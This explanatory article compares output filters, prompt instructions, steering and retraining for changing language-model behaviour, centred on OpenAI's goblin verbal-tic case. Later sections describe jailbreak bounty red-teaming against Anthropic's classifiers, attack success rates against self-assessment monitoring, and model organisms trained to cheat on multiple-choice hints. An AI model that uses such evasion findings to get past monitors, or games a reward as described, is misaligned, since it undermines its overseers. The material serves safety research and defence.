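# Changing a language model's behaviour: output filters compared with training

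## How a language model acquires behaviour and where it can be changed

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Sometimes a developer finds that a model does something unwanted, such as giving out a private phone number, falling back on a racial stereotype, or using the same odd word in answer after answer. The developer can catch the unwanted text before a user reads it, or train the model further in the hope that it stops producing such text. The results may look identical to the user, but only further training changes the model itself.

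### Tokens, weights and activations

The pieces of text are called tokens, and each is a word or part of a word. In English, most tokens correspond roughly to words, while words in other languages are split into smaller pieces. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a German title of twelve words.

The model computes a probability for every token that might come next, given the tokens so far. In the textbook's example, the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. If it picked "all", the most probable next token is "the", at 0.77. Repeating these steps can produce a whole essay. So when people speak of a model's behaviour, they mean that certain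 tokens are much more probable than others in certain contexts.

The model computes the probabilities from two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has about 405 billion of them, and they stay fixed while people use it. Activations are the numbers the network computes as it processes a particular text to make a prediction. Each layer produces a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. That list usually has between 768 and 12,288 numbers, according to *Week 2*, a Northeastern University course page.

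A prompt, the text that a user or developer gives the model, can change its behaviour considerably. A few worked examples in the prompt often help a model with an unfamiliar task. But the prompt changes only the context and the activations, not the weights, and as Jurafsky and Martin point out, the model loses whatever it picked up from a conversation when the conversation ends.

### How training sets the weights

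Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The network processes billions or trillions of tokens, mostly from the web, and predicts each token from the ones before it. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the right token more probable. The network picks up grammar, arithmetic, the names of authors and various prejudices without being taught them explicitly, because they all help with prediction. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably respond to requests. When researchers asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced a similar request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old.

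Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) deals with that problem. The developer collects tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions, each with a good response, and trains the model to reproduce the response given the instruction. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but only its predictions of the response are used to correct it. Some of the responses are refusals, so the model also learns to turn down requests such as one for someone's social security number.

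Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, in which a person or another model has marked one response as better. Training makes the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less probable, so developers can use it to discourage particular outputs. The chosen response need not be good. One pair in a widely used dataset concerns whether ketchup is a smoothie, and the chosen response, which won because the other was just "Yes", states that all processed food sold in bottles in the United States is called a smoothie. Many developers then add reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. The formulas for these methods and their practical differences are covered in the comparison of fine-tuning and preference training.

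### Learned associations

A learned association is a link between inputs, ideas and responses that a model acquires in training and stores in its weights. The term covers things that look quite different from each other in text.

A language model can learn facts about people from its training text. A model trained on enough text about Virginia Woolf will complete "'A Room of One's Own' was written by" with her name. No developer would want to remove that fact, but a private citizen's phone number or medical history can enter the weights in the same way.

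A language model can also acquire social stereotypes. A model that meets many sentences like "The professor said that he", an example from Jurafsky and Martin, may come to associate professors with male pronouns. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) looked for racial stereotypes in Llama 3. An explicit prompt asked how far the model agreed that black is related to "revolver" and white to "wallet", while an implicit prompt only asked it to match the words. The safety-trained version mostly rejected the explicit statement but still made the match. A model can evidently reject a stereotype when asked about it directly and still apply it in another task.

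The third example is a verbal habit. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that, starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. A reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality had given creature metaphors overly high scores. The company applied the reward only when that personality was switched on, but the metaphors also appeared when the personality was off.

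A model can answer a factual question correctly because two words often appear together, without having learned anything it can reason with. To separate word association from usable knowledge, Zhang, Li and Wu, in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, invented facts that no model could have been trained on before, such as that the capital of Andoria is Copperton and that Copperton is famous for its lion. One set of training texts stated each fact outright in ten different wordings. The other set only implied it. A passage would give several cities a colour each and then say that the capital of the country was the green one, so that the right city appeared beside the country no more often than the wrong ones did.

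After training on either set, LLaMA 3 8B answered simple questions about the facts with 100% accuracy. On questions that required combining two facts, such as which animal the capital of Andoria is famous for, the model trained on plain statements got 38.8% right and the model trained on the indirect passages got 92.5%. Models trained on plain statements also did poorly on a negation test. They gave the city's name almost the same probability after "the capital is not" as after "the capital is", because they had learned little more than which words go together.

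These were small batches of made-up facts. A well-known fact appears in thousands of forms in pretraining data, so it is more likely to be of the usable kind. Still, a direct question cannot distinguish the two kinds, which is a problem for anyone trying to remove an association. It seems quite possible to train away the direct answer while leaving the model able to use the fact in a longer chain of reasoning.

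### Where a developer can intervene

*Controlling Large Language Model Outputs* (Ji, Goldstein and Lohn, 2023) sorts the available techniques by stage of development: editing the pretraining data, supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from feedback, and controls on prompts and outputs. Three years later, the list has held up well but needs one addition, methods that act on the model's activations.

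| Point of intervention | What the developer does | Do the weights change? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Deletes, adds or rewrites examples | Yes, in any model trained on the new data; a finished model stays as it was |
| Weights | Trains the model further, or edits the weights directly | Yes |
| Activations | Adds a vector while the model runs (steering) | No |
| Prompt | Adds an instruction, or screens and rewrites the user's text | No |
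| Generated text | Blocks, replaces or resamples the output | No |

Training-time methods change the training data or the weights. All other methods are output-level methods, because they change what users see but not the weights. Steering acts inside the network but doesn't change the weights, so it is an output-level method, like filtering.

Steering relies on the finding that many concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations. A researcher runs the model on pairs of texts, one with the concept and one without, and averages the differences between their activations. Adding a multiple of the resulting vector to the activations while the model runs strengthens the concept, and subtracting it weakens it. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) uses five pairs of prompts with a hundred questions each, which gives 500 differences to average per layer.

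An output filter checks each of the model's responses before the user sees it. The simplest filter is a list of banned words, but more often it is a separate classifier trained on examples that people have labelled as harmful.

Timing can determine where a developer changes a model's behaviour, as the goblins show. OpenAI changed its training by removing the faulty reward and filtering creature words out of the data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, so for that model the company added an instruction to the prompt of Codex, its coding tool. It also published a command that removes the instruction, for users who wanted the goblins back. The command is good evidence that the instruction had not removed the habit from the weights.

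### Suppression and removal

An output filter, by definition, cannot alter the associations in the model whose output it screens. If a developer trains the next model on filtered text, the training, not the filter, changes that model's weights. The open questions are whether this limitation matters, whether training does any better, and how anyone could tell.

Suppression makes a behaviour rarer, whether or not the association behind it has changed. Removal changes the model so that nobody can any longer detect the association or easily restore it. A filter can only suppress, while training might do either, and a method's name is a poor guide to which. For example, "unlearning" usually means training intended to make a model lose particular knowledge or the influence of particular data. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, divides unlearning methods by whether they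 aim at removal or suppression, then reviews findings that many of the methods aimed at removal may in practice only suppress.

Whether suppression is enough depends on the purpose. Ren and colleagues suggest that data protection law may demand strong guarantees that data has been removed, while a developer who wants to keep harmful knowledge from users may need only to control the output. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, are more sceptical about treating suppression and removal as substitutes for each other. They note that a filter against images of Spiderman probably has to recognise Spiderman, so the system as a whole must keep some knowledge of what it hides.

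They also show that removing training data does not guarantee that the output goes away, just as blocking the output does not remove what the model learned. Suppose a developer deletes a phone number from the training data and trains a new model from scratch, which is about as thorough as removal gets. The new model will still have learned the format of phone numbers and could generate that one. If the deleted records concerned one patient, the model may have learned from similar patients, and a user who types in a few details about the missing one could get back a correct guess about their health.

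Researchers disagree about what counts as removing knowledge or a capability from a model. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) defines "true forgetting" as behaving like a model trained from scratch without the data, which remains an open challenge for large models. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) requires that the knowledge be unrecoverable from the activations as well as from the output. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) uses a much weaker standard, counting a capability as erased if no prompt, password or trigger brings it back, even if light fine-tuning can restore some of it.

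The easier standard makes sense for a model that outsiders can reach only through prompts, but it is too lenient for a model that will be trained again. Models usually are, since developers train them in several rounds and anyone who downloads a model with public weights can fine-tune it. This further training can bring back a suppressed behaviour, which is called reactivation. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, study reactivation with model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to show a fault so that researchers can test remedies. One of theirs cheats on multiple-choice questions by following planted hints to the wrong answer. After suppressing the cheating, they train the model again, either on the data that caused the fault or on unrelated reasoning exercises, and measure how much of the cheating returns.

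Further training is one way to test whether an association is still there, and probing the activations is another. A probe is a simple classifier, or just a measured direction, used to detect from a model's activations whether a concept is present. *RAPTOR* (2026), for example, fits logistic classifiers to the activations of a model whose weights stay frozen. If a probe can reliably pick out the texts that involve a supposedly deleted fact, the network still contains some information about that fact.

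Finding information in a model with a probe does not show that the model uses it. *Line of Sight* (2025), a study of models that handle both images and text, warns that probes often find features with no causal role in the model's behaviour, and it uses steering to check for one. The researchers show the model a picture of one thing, add the vector for another, and check whether the caption changes to match. If the caption stays the same, there is no evidence that the model uses the vector.

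## Tracing an unwanted habit to its source

To remove a behaviour rather than just hide it, a developer has to find out what in training produced it. OpenAI did this for the goblin habit, and its account describes the search from the first complaints to the fixes. It also covers GPT-5.5, for which most of the fixes came too late.

### Counting the creatures

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking its answers for verbal tics. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurring expression or pattern that is only weakly connected to what the context calls for. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use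 of "gremlin" by 52%.

A 175% rise means the word "goblin" appeared 2.75 times as often. A rare word can increase that much and still be rare, and OpenAI didn't find the level especially alarming. No failed test or jump in a training metric pointed to a cause. The clue came only with GPT-5.4, when staff and users noticed an even bigger rise.

This time the company split the counts by personality, a ChatGPT setting that gives the model a particular tone. The Nerdy personality came with a system prompt, standing instructions placed before the conversation, which told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses.

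OpenAI took this as evidence against a general internet fashion, which would have spread the word more evenly. That argument is sound, but it doesn't show that training was the cause, because a playful prompt will draw playful words out of any model. The change between releases is stronger evidence. According to OpenAI's charts, goblin mentions under Nerdy were 3,881% higher in GPT-5.4 than in GPT-5.2, or about 40 times as high. Unless someone had rewritten the prompt in between, something in training must have changed.

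### Finding the reward

During reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, called rollouts, for the reward to score. OpenAI used Codex to compare rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts for the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, giving higher scores to the responses with those words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

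Comparing responses to the same task rules out differences between tasks as the reason goblin responses scored higher. But those responses may also have been more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favoured that playfulness rather than the word "goblin". A cleaner test would replace "goblin" with a plain word in one response and score it again, but OpenAI's account doesn't describe such a test. Training makes everything in a high-scoring response more probable, so the model would become more likely to say "goblin" in either case. The distinction matters for the fix, because a developer who penalises creature words but keeps rewarding the same sort of whimsy may get a similar habit, such as mentioning wizards.

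The 76.2% is a share of datasets, so it measures how consistent the preference was, not how strong. Even a weak preference can have a large effect when training applies it repeatedly.

### How the habit spread

OpenAI had applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt, yet a third of the goblin mentions came from other conversations. To check whether the style was carrying over, the company tracked how often the model mentioned goblins during training, with and without the prompt. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. To illustrate with invented numbers, if mentions rose from 4% to 8% of responses with the prompt, they might have risen from 0.1% to 0.2% without it. The same weights produce both kinds of response, so a change to them that makes goblins more likely after one prompt can also make them more likely after others.

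In the released models, the change looks much less even across personalities. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, mentions rose by 737% under the Quirky personality, 265% under Friendly and 64% under Default, and fell under Efficient and Professional. These figures may differ from the training curves partly because they come from real conversations, in which people who choose Professional probably ask for different things. But the order of the personalities suggests that the model learned to link creature metaphors with a playful style in general, not just with the wording of one prompt.

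There was a second route by which the habit could spread. Developers often reuse a model's own responses as examples for SFT, and OpenAI describes the feedback loop that can result:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded responses contain a distinctive tic.
3. The tic becomes more common in the rollouts.
4. The developer uses some of the rollouts as SFT data.
5. Training on that data makes the model produce the tic still more readily.

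The original reward is needed only to start the habit. Once enough fine-tuning examples mention goblins, the next model can learn to mention them as part of ordinary good writing.

OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons used in the same way, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate. These examples could have fed the loop, but the search does not show how much of GPT-5.5's habit came from them. To measure that, someone would have to train two copies of a model, with and without the creature examples, which is expensive for a model of that size but feasible for a small one. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), for instance, deliberately trains a goblin habit into a model using data generated under the opening words of the Nerdy prompt.

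### Three remedies

| Remedy | What it changed | What it left as it was |
|---|---|---|
| Retiring the Nerdy personality, March 2026 | The prompts that ChatGPT users could choose | The weights of every existing model |
| Removing the reward and filtering creature words out of the training data | The training of later models | GPT-5.5, whose training had already begun, and all earlier models |
| Adding an instruction to Codex for GPT-5.5 | The context in which the model writes code | The model's weights, and its behaviour in other products |

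Retiring the Nerdy personality quickly reduced goblin mentions from GPT-5.4 Thinking. But this was an output-level method, much like deleting a prompt. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, and it still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

Only the change to the reward and the data addressed the cause. OpenAI wanted to stop goblins from appearing too often or in the wrong places, without making the model forget them, which it needs for fairy tales. A vocabulary filter is rather imprecise for this, since it can delete a good article about pigeons and keep an example written in the style that caused the problem.

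### Taking the instruction out again

Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reports that users found the Codex instruction in late April 2026, within about a week of GPT-5.5's release. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reproduces the instruction, which appears twice and bans mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and all other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". The creatures it names are the ones that OpenAI reports as tic words, and frogs are not among them.

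OpenAI's command for bringing the goblins back deletes every line containing "goblins" from Codex's instructions and starts Codex with the rest. This is a good test of whether the ban was only suppressing the habit, because the model and the other instructions stay the same.

The experiment can't show where the habit came from, because a habit picked up from fantasy novels in pretraining would come back in the same way. It also doesn't test whether removing the reward or filtering the data works, because those changes came too late for GPT-5.5. The rest of the Codex prompt may also encourage a playful tone, so the goblin count may reflect that prompt as well as the weights.

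Evidence from outside Codex helps with this last problem. Gizmodo describes chat logs from a Google employee whose agents ran GPT-5.5 in a different program, OpenClaw. At least one agent used "goblin" several times in a day, roughly where a person might say "thingy". Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, tracked creature words across the GPT models using prompts that did not ban them. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a LessWrong forum post, presents Arena's chart as evidence that the habit was real.

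*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* then tried to draw out the goblins directly, and mostly failed. The test put short questions to five models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, ten times each, first with no system prompt and then with the one from Codex. Asked for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time in both conditions. Asked what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, it never mentioned goblins. The paper took these results as evidence against an origin in training from human feedback and leaned towards a weak tendency that coding personas sometimes bring out, but OpenAI's data pointed to a training reward.

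The questions were probably the wrong ones, because goblins appeared as metaphors in explanations and long working sessions, and one-word answers leave no room for metaphor. The sample of ten answers was also very small, and finding no goblins in it is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as about 26%. A tester needs about 3,000 responses for a 95% chance of seeing a habit that appears once in a thousand.

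One result did change sharply with the prompt. GPT-5.5 called goblins "bad" all ten times without a system prompt, and "good" all ten times with the Codex prompt, which forbids mentioning them. But the Codex prompt is more than 3,500 words long, so this comparison doesn't show which part of it caused the change. OpenAI's command removes only the ban, which isolates the ban's effect.

### Whether later models still had it

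ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins after OpenAI explained the habit. TidBITS's *ChatGPT's Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI's Fixes* (2026) reports a long conversation about a presentation, less than a week after the explanation, in which ChatGPT mentioned them repeatedly, with lines such as "The spreadsheet goblin is still a goblin." The article doesn't name the model, but given the date it was probably GPT-5.5 or an older one.

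The evidence is thin for GPT-5.6 Sol, which followed in the summer. *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*, a round-up of reactions by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes an OpenAI employee who thought people were not talking enough about "goblinbench". The term might refer to an internal count or just be a joke, and the quote includes no score. The round-up's comments on Sol's writing are mostly favourable, and none mentions goblins. In August, OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) promised more focused answers and less formatting, but did not mention creatures.

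The review by Wu and colleagues extends to 1 October 2026, so it includes GPT-6 Astra. They cite complaints about that model's dense wording and repeated explanations, and they found few comparable measurements of tics in any of the newest models.

The habit has probably faded, since users spotted it quickly in the spring and would likely have complained again if it had continued. But there seems to be no published count for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 to confirm this. Even a count of zero wouldn't show which change had worked, because OpenAI both removed the reward and filtered the data.

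### Applying the procedure to other habits

A developer can trace many other habits in the same way, starting with a count. Wu and colleagues propose two measures for a pattern $p$ in a set of $N$ responses:

$$I_p = \frac{\text{responses that contain } p}{N}$$

$$U_p = \frac{\text{responses that contain } p \text{ where it is out of place}}{N}$$

A program can compute $I_p$ with a word search, but people have to judge the cases for $U_p$. Both are necessary. In the GPT-5.5 data, for example, mentions of frogs were common enough to attract notice, but most were appropriate, so a developer who looked only at $I_p$ might have trained the model to avoid them unnecessarily. Counting uses per thousand words is also useful, because longer responses give any word more chances to appear.

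The next step is to split the count by whatever varies between conversations, such as the system prompt, product, model version and language. The developer should keep the split when measuring a remedy, because the total can fall even if the model hasn't changed. For example, if every user of the Nerdy personality had switched to another one and seen goblins mentioned at the average rate for the others, total mentions would have fallen by about 66%, by OpenAI's figures.

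Comparing rewards requires the stored rollouts and their scores, which outsiders rarely have. If the habit came from supervised fine-tuning alone, there is no reward to examine, and the developer can go straight to the training data. The search should cover more than the words that prompted it. OpenAI started with two creatures and ended up with six, including raccoons, which a filter for the original two would have missed. Wu and colleagues also advise finding candidate words in one sample and measuring them in another, since a word picked for its frequency in one sample may be frequent there by chance.

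Before applying any remedy, the developer needs to measure a baseline rate for the habit under each condition, using a fixed set of prompts, both with and without any instruction that suppresses it. The prompts should resemble real use and produce enough responses to catch a rare behaviour. The developer should also record the exact model version and the date. In September 2026, Xiaomi replaced its MiMo-V2.6-Pro model with a version meant to repeat itself less, but kept the same name. A customer who added an instruction against repetition that week, and measured before and after, could easily have attributed the effect of Xiaomi's update to the instruction.

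## Blocking outputs and instructing the model

A developer can add a word to a filter or a sentence to a prompt in minutes, but another round of training takes much longer. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 an instruction about goblins for this reason. A filter discards some answers after the model produces them, while an instruction changes the text the model responds to, so it can make any answer more or less probable.

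### Word lists and trained classifiers

A list of banned words takes very little compute to run, and anyone can read it to see what it will block, but someone has to decide what counts as a match. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026), a study of instructions that forbid a word, matched whole words and ignored capitalisation, so "PARIS" matched "Paris" but "Parisian" did not. Any such list, like OpenAI's filter for creature words, will block some legitimate uses and let through answers that express the unwanted idea in other words.

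A trained classifier can do better on both counts, because it learns from examples of whole texts. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic, the developer of Claude, builds its classifiers. The team starts with a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules that define what to permit and what to block. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, permit explanations of high-school chemistry and forbid help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model writes questions and answers of both kinds, other programs translate and paraphrase them, and the team trains the classifiers on the result. To change what the system blocks, the developer edits the rules and retrains the classifiers, without changing the model that talks to users.

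One classifier reads the user's prompt and another reads the answer. The output classifier has to judge unfinished text, because chatbots show their answers as they generate them. At every token it estimates the probability that the complete answer will turn out to be harmful, and the system uses the highest estimate so far:

$$s_t = \max_{\tau \le t} \sigma(z_\tau)$$

Here $z_\tau$ is the classifier's raw score at token $\tau$, and $\sigma$ converts it to a number between 0 and 1. When $s_t$ passes a threshold, the system stops the answer.

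When a filter detects a problem, the system can block the answer, or discard it and ask the model for another. It can also direct the user to support, as Anthropic does on Claude.ai with a classifier that looks for signs of suicidal thinking.

### What resampling does

Resampling means repeating that last step until an answer passes the filter. Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $A$ be the set of answers that the filter accepts. The probability that a single try passes is

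$$p(A \mid x) = \sum_{y \in A} p(y \mid x).$$

For the user to receive an accepted answer $y$ on try number $k$, the first $k-1$ tries must fail and the next must produce $y$. Adding up over all values of $k$ gives the probability $q(y \mid x)$ that the user sees $y$:

$$q(y \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \bigl(1 - p(A \mid x)\bigr)^{k-1} p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(A \mid x)} \quad \text{for } y \in A,$$

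and $q(y \mid x) = 0$ for every other answer. The filter divides the probability of every accepted answer by the same number, so for any two of them

$$\frac{q(y_1 \mid x)}{q(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{p(y_1 \mid x)}{p(y_2 \mid x)}.$$

In *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) call this the simplest unbiased way to sample from a model under a constraint. "Unbiased" here is a statistical term meaning that the accepted answers keep the proportions the model gave them. If the model is twice as likely to give a stereotyped answer as a neutral one, and both pass the filter, users will see the stereotyped one twice as often.

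Suppose a model answers some question with a stereotype 55% of the time, and that a banned word appears in some of those answers.

| Kind of answer | Before the filter | After resampling |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped, with the banned word | 10% | 0% |
| Stereotyped, without the banned word | 45% | 50% |
| Neutral | 45% | 50% |

The filter accepts 90% of answers. Stereotyped answers without the banned word and answers that aren't stereotyped each made up 45% of the original total, so each now makes up 45/90, or 50%, of the accepted answers. The filter removes the banned word completely but only reduces stereotyped answers from 55% to 50%, so a developer who counted only the word would wrongly report total success.

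A better detector would help a lot. Suppose a classifier caught 80% of the stereotyped answers, whatever their wording, and never blocked a neutral one. The model would still produce stereotyped answers 55% of the time, but only 11% of the original answers would get through as stereotypes, along with the 45% that were neutral. Stereotypes would then make up about 20% of what users see. The result depends almost entirely on how well the filter detects what the developer objects to.

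Resampling also takes extra computation. The average number of tries is $1/p(A \mid x)$, which is only 1.1 in the example but 100 for a prompt where the filter accepts one answer in a hundred. As *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) points out, the number of tries has no guaranteed upper limit. A product therefore needs a maximum number of tries and a standard message for when they run out. They will run out most often on prompts where the unwanted behaviour is strongest.

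Masking avoids repeated tries by setting the probability of a forbidden token to zero as the model writes, so that the model picks from the rest. The results can differ from those of resampling. Suppose a model begins a phrase with "spreadsheet" or "formula", each half the time. After "spreadsheet" it writes "goblin" 90% of the time and "error" 10%, and after "formula" it always writes "error". With "goblin" banned, resampling produces "spreadsheet error" 9% of the time and "formula error" 91%. Masking produces each of them 50% of the time, because "spreadsheet" is already in the text when the ban applies. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the exact correction, which weights each possible next token by the chance that the model would go on to finish an acceptable answer. In the example, this multiplies the probability of "spreadsheet" by 0.1 and that of "formula" by 1, which gives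 the same percentages as resampling once they are rescaled to total 100%. However, those chances are rarely known in advance.

### Counting the errors

A highly accurate filter can still make many mistakes when it checks a lot of text. In an example with invented but realistic figures, a model writes a million replies, of which 0.5% are bad, and a classifier catches 95% of the bad ones and wrongly blocks 0.4% of the good ones.

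| | Bad replies | Good replies |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the model | 5,000 | 995,000 |
| Blocked | 4,750 | 3,980 |
| Shown to users | 250 | 991,020 |

Only 54% of the 8,730 blocked replies were bad. As the behaviour gets rarer, a larger share of blocks are mistakes. If 0.05% of replies were bad, the same classifier would miss 25 bad replies and block 475, but it would also block 3,998 good ones, so roughly nine blocks in ten would be mistakes. A developer who first reduces a behaviour by training may therefore find that the filter mostly blocks good replies.

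A stricter threshold catches more harmful content but also blocks more that is harmless. Sharma and colleagues capped the share of harmless conversations that their system could refuse, then chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks within those caps. The technology writer Loukides argues that no guardrail can stop every danger while letting through everything harmless, and Anthropic warns its users that its safety filters can make both kinds of error.

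### How good classifiers have become

The best case for filtering comes from work on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give harmful information it would normally refuse. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, offering up to $15,000 for getting it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. After an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody had submitted a method that got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. But this prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, too much to be usable as a product.

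The team then built a more practical system for chemical weapons alone. In automated tests with jailbreaks unlike those in its training data, the guarded model refused more than 95% of attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers. On 5,000 ordinary conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Covering all four kinds of weapon, with the improved method and the wider set of rules, led to more false alarms, at a rate of about 1.74% on ordinary traffic.

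Sharma and colleagues also compared the classifiers with safety training on a sample of their attackers' prompts. A model with no safety training gave a harmful answer to about 16% of them, and safety training reduced that to about 14%. Adding the input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. The attackers had been working against a safety-trained model, so the comparison probably makes training look weaker than it would on plain harmful requests.

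A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) greatly reduced the compute this method needs in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They began with a classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt, since some answers look harmless on their own. It was more robust than the older pair of classifiers but used about 50% more compute. They then arranged the checks in two stages, so that a light classifier screened every conversation and a stronger one checked only the suspicious ones, about a tenth of the traffic. In the final system the light classifier is a probe, which adds almost no compute because it reads activations the model has already produced.

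The final system used over 40 times less computation than the single classifier Cunningham and colleagues began with, which works out at roughly 27 times less than the older pair. In a trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of conversations. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, no method got answers to all eight test questions in the detail an undefended model would give. Determined users can still get past filters, and Cunningham and colleagues accept that no defence is perfectly robust.

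A filter also works only on the text that passes through it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off from May 2025 to April 2026 on platforms where contractors converse with Claude to provide feedback for training. Anthropic later had a model review the human messages, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate attack exercises, and staff who read the 62 found no clearly concerning misuse. Safety training doesn't have this weakness, because it changes the model's weights, which are used wherever the model runs.

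### Asking the model to assess itself

Since June 2026, Anthropic has also used Claude to check its own conversations. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, explain the procedure:

1. Claude answers the user as usual.
2. The system adds a short instruction, asking Claude to reflect on the safety of the conversation.
3. Claude writes a brief assessment: whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should look at it, whether Claude refused, and why it reached this view.

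The user sees none of this. The check takes little extra computation because the intermediate results from processing the conversation are still in memory, so the model only has to process the instruction and write a few tokens. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！* (2026), puts the extra computation at under 2%.

At a false-positive rate of 1%, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger model had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with the stronger model, so a harmful conversation that both models overlooked wouldn't count as a miss. The method seems to work better on larger models. According to 凤凰网, the smallest of four models caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, at the same false-positive rate. Claude also recognised most fraud when the team had left fraud out of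 its training examples, so it had learned more than a list of categories.

It was much less effective at blocking attacks live, reducing their success rate only from 79% to 54%. Anthropic runs it in the background and groups its flags by organisation every night, so that reviewers can find accounts with several serious flags in a day. False positives do less harm in this use. Live blocking with a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly stop 10,000 of every million harmless conversations, but reviewers can work down a ranked list and stop before they reach most of the false positives.

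Self-assessment is partly a training method, since Claude has to learn it. A stronger model supplied example assessments for supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning followed. During fine-tuning, only errors in the assessment affected the weights, not errors in the user's text or Claude's answer. The aim was to change how Claude reports on a conversation without changing how it replies.

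O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that the same weights produce the answer and then judge it. A prompt that persuades the model to help may also persuade it that helping was fine. The weak result for live blocking gives this objection some support, but it doesn't show why the attacks succeeded.

The problem may be worse for habits than for misuse. If training has rewarded goblin metaphors, the model might fail to flag them when it rechecks its answer. A separate classifier is safer, but perhaps not by much, because developers often build classifiers from their own models. Sharma and colleagues built the classifiers for their first system from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model the classifiers were guarding.

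Companies combine filters with other safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists blocking safeguards alongside alignment, sandboxing and monitoring. When Anthropic's systems flag harmful outputs, the company may update the reward used in training or just reword the instructions in the model's prompt.

### What an instruction does

Adding an instruction $i$ to the prompt replaces $p(y \mid x)$ with $p(y \mid x, i)$. Unlike resampling, this can change the ratio between any two answers. In the earlier example, 45% of answers expressed a stereotype without using the banned word, and an instruction to avoid stereotypes might reduce that share. It might also change other answers unintentionally, and it may have little effect on answers that the weights already make very probable.

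Rana measured that competition in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model with public weights. The study used 2,500 questions with an obvious one-word answer, such as the capital of France. For each question, Rana first measured $P_0$, the probability that the model would give the obvious word when free to do so. The prompt then banned that word by name, and the model answered 16 times. When $P_0$ was below 0.2, the model used the banned word in 5% of its answers. When $P_0$ was 0.8 or more, it did so in 44%. A curve fitted to all 40,000 answers describes the trend:

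$$P(\text{violation}) = \sigma(-2.95 + 2.76\,P_0)$$

So an instruction is least reliable against the strongest associations. The curve is an average, and results for individual questions varied widely around it.

Rana then looked inside the model. Each layer has two main parts, an attention mechanism, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes the result. In the last six of the 28 layers, the feed-forward networks raised the banned word's raw score whether or not the model went on to obey, so the association was evidently still active when it obeyed. In the last layer, on questions with a high $P_0$, the feed-forward network added 12.4 to the score when the model disobeyed and 9.7 when it obeyed. Attention lowered the score by 0.8 and 1.2 respectively.

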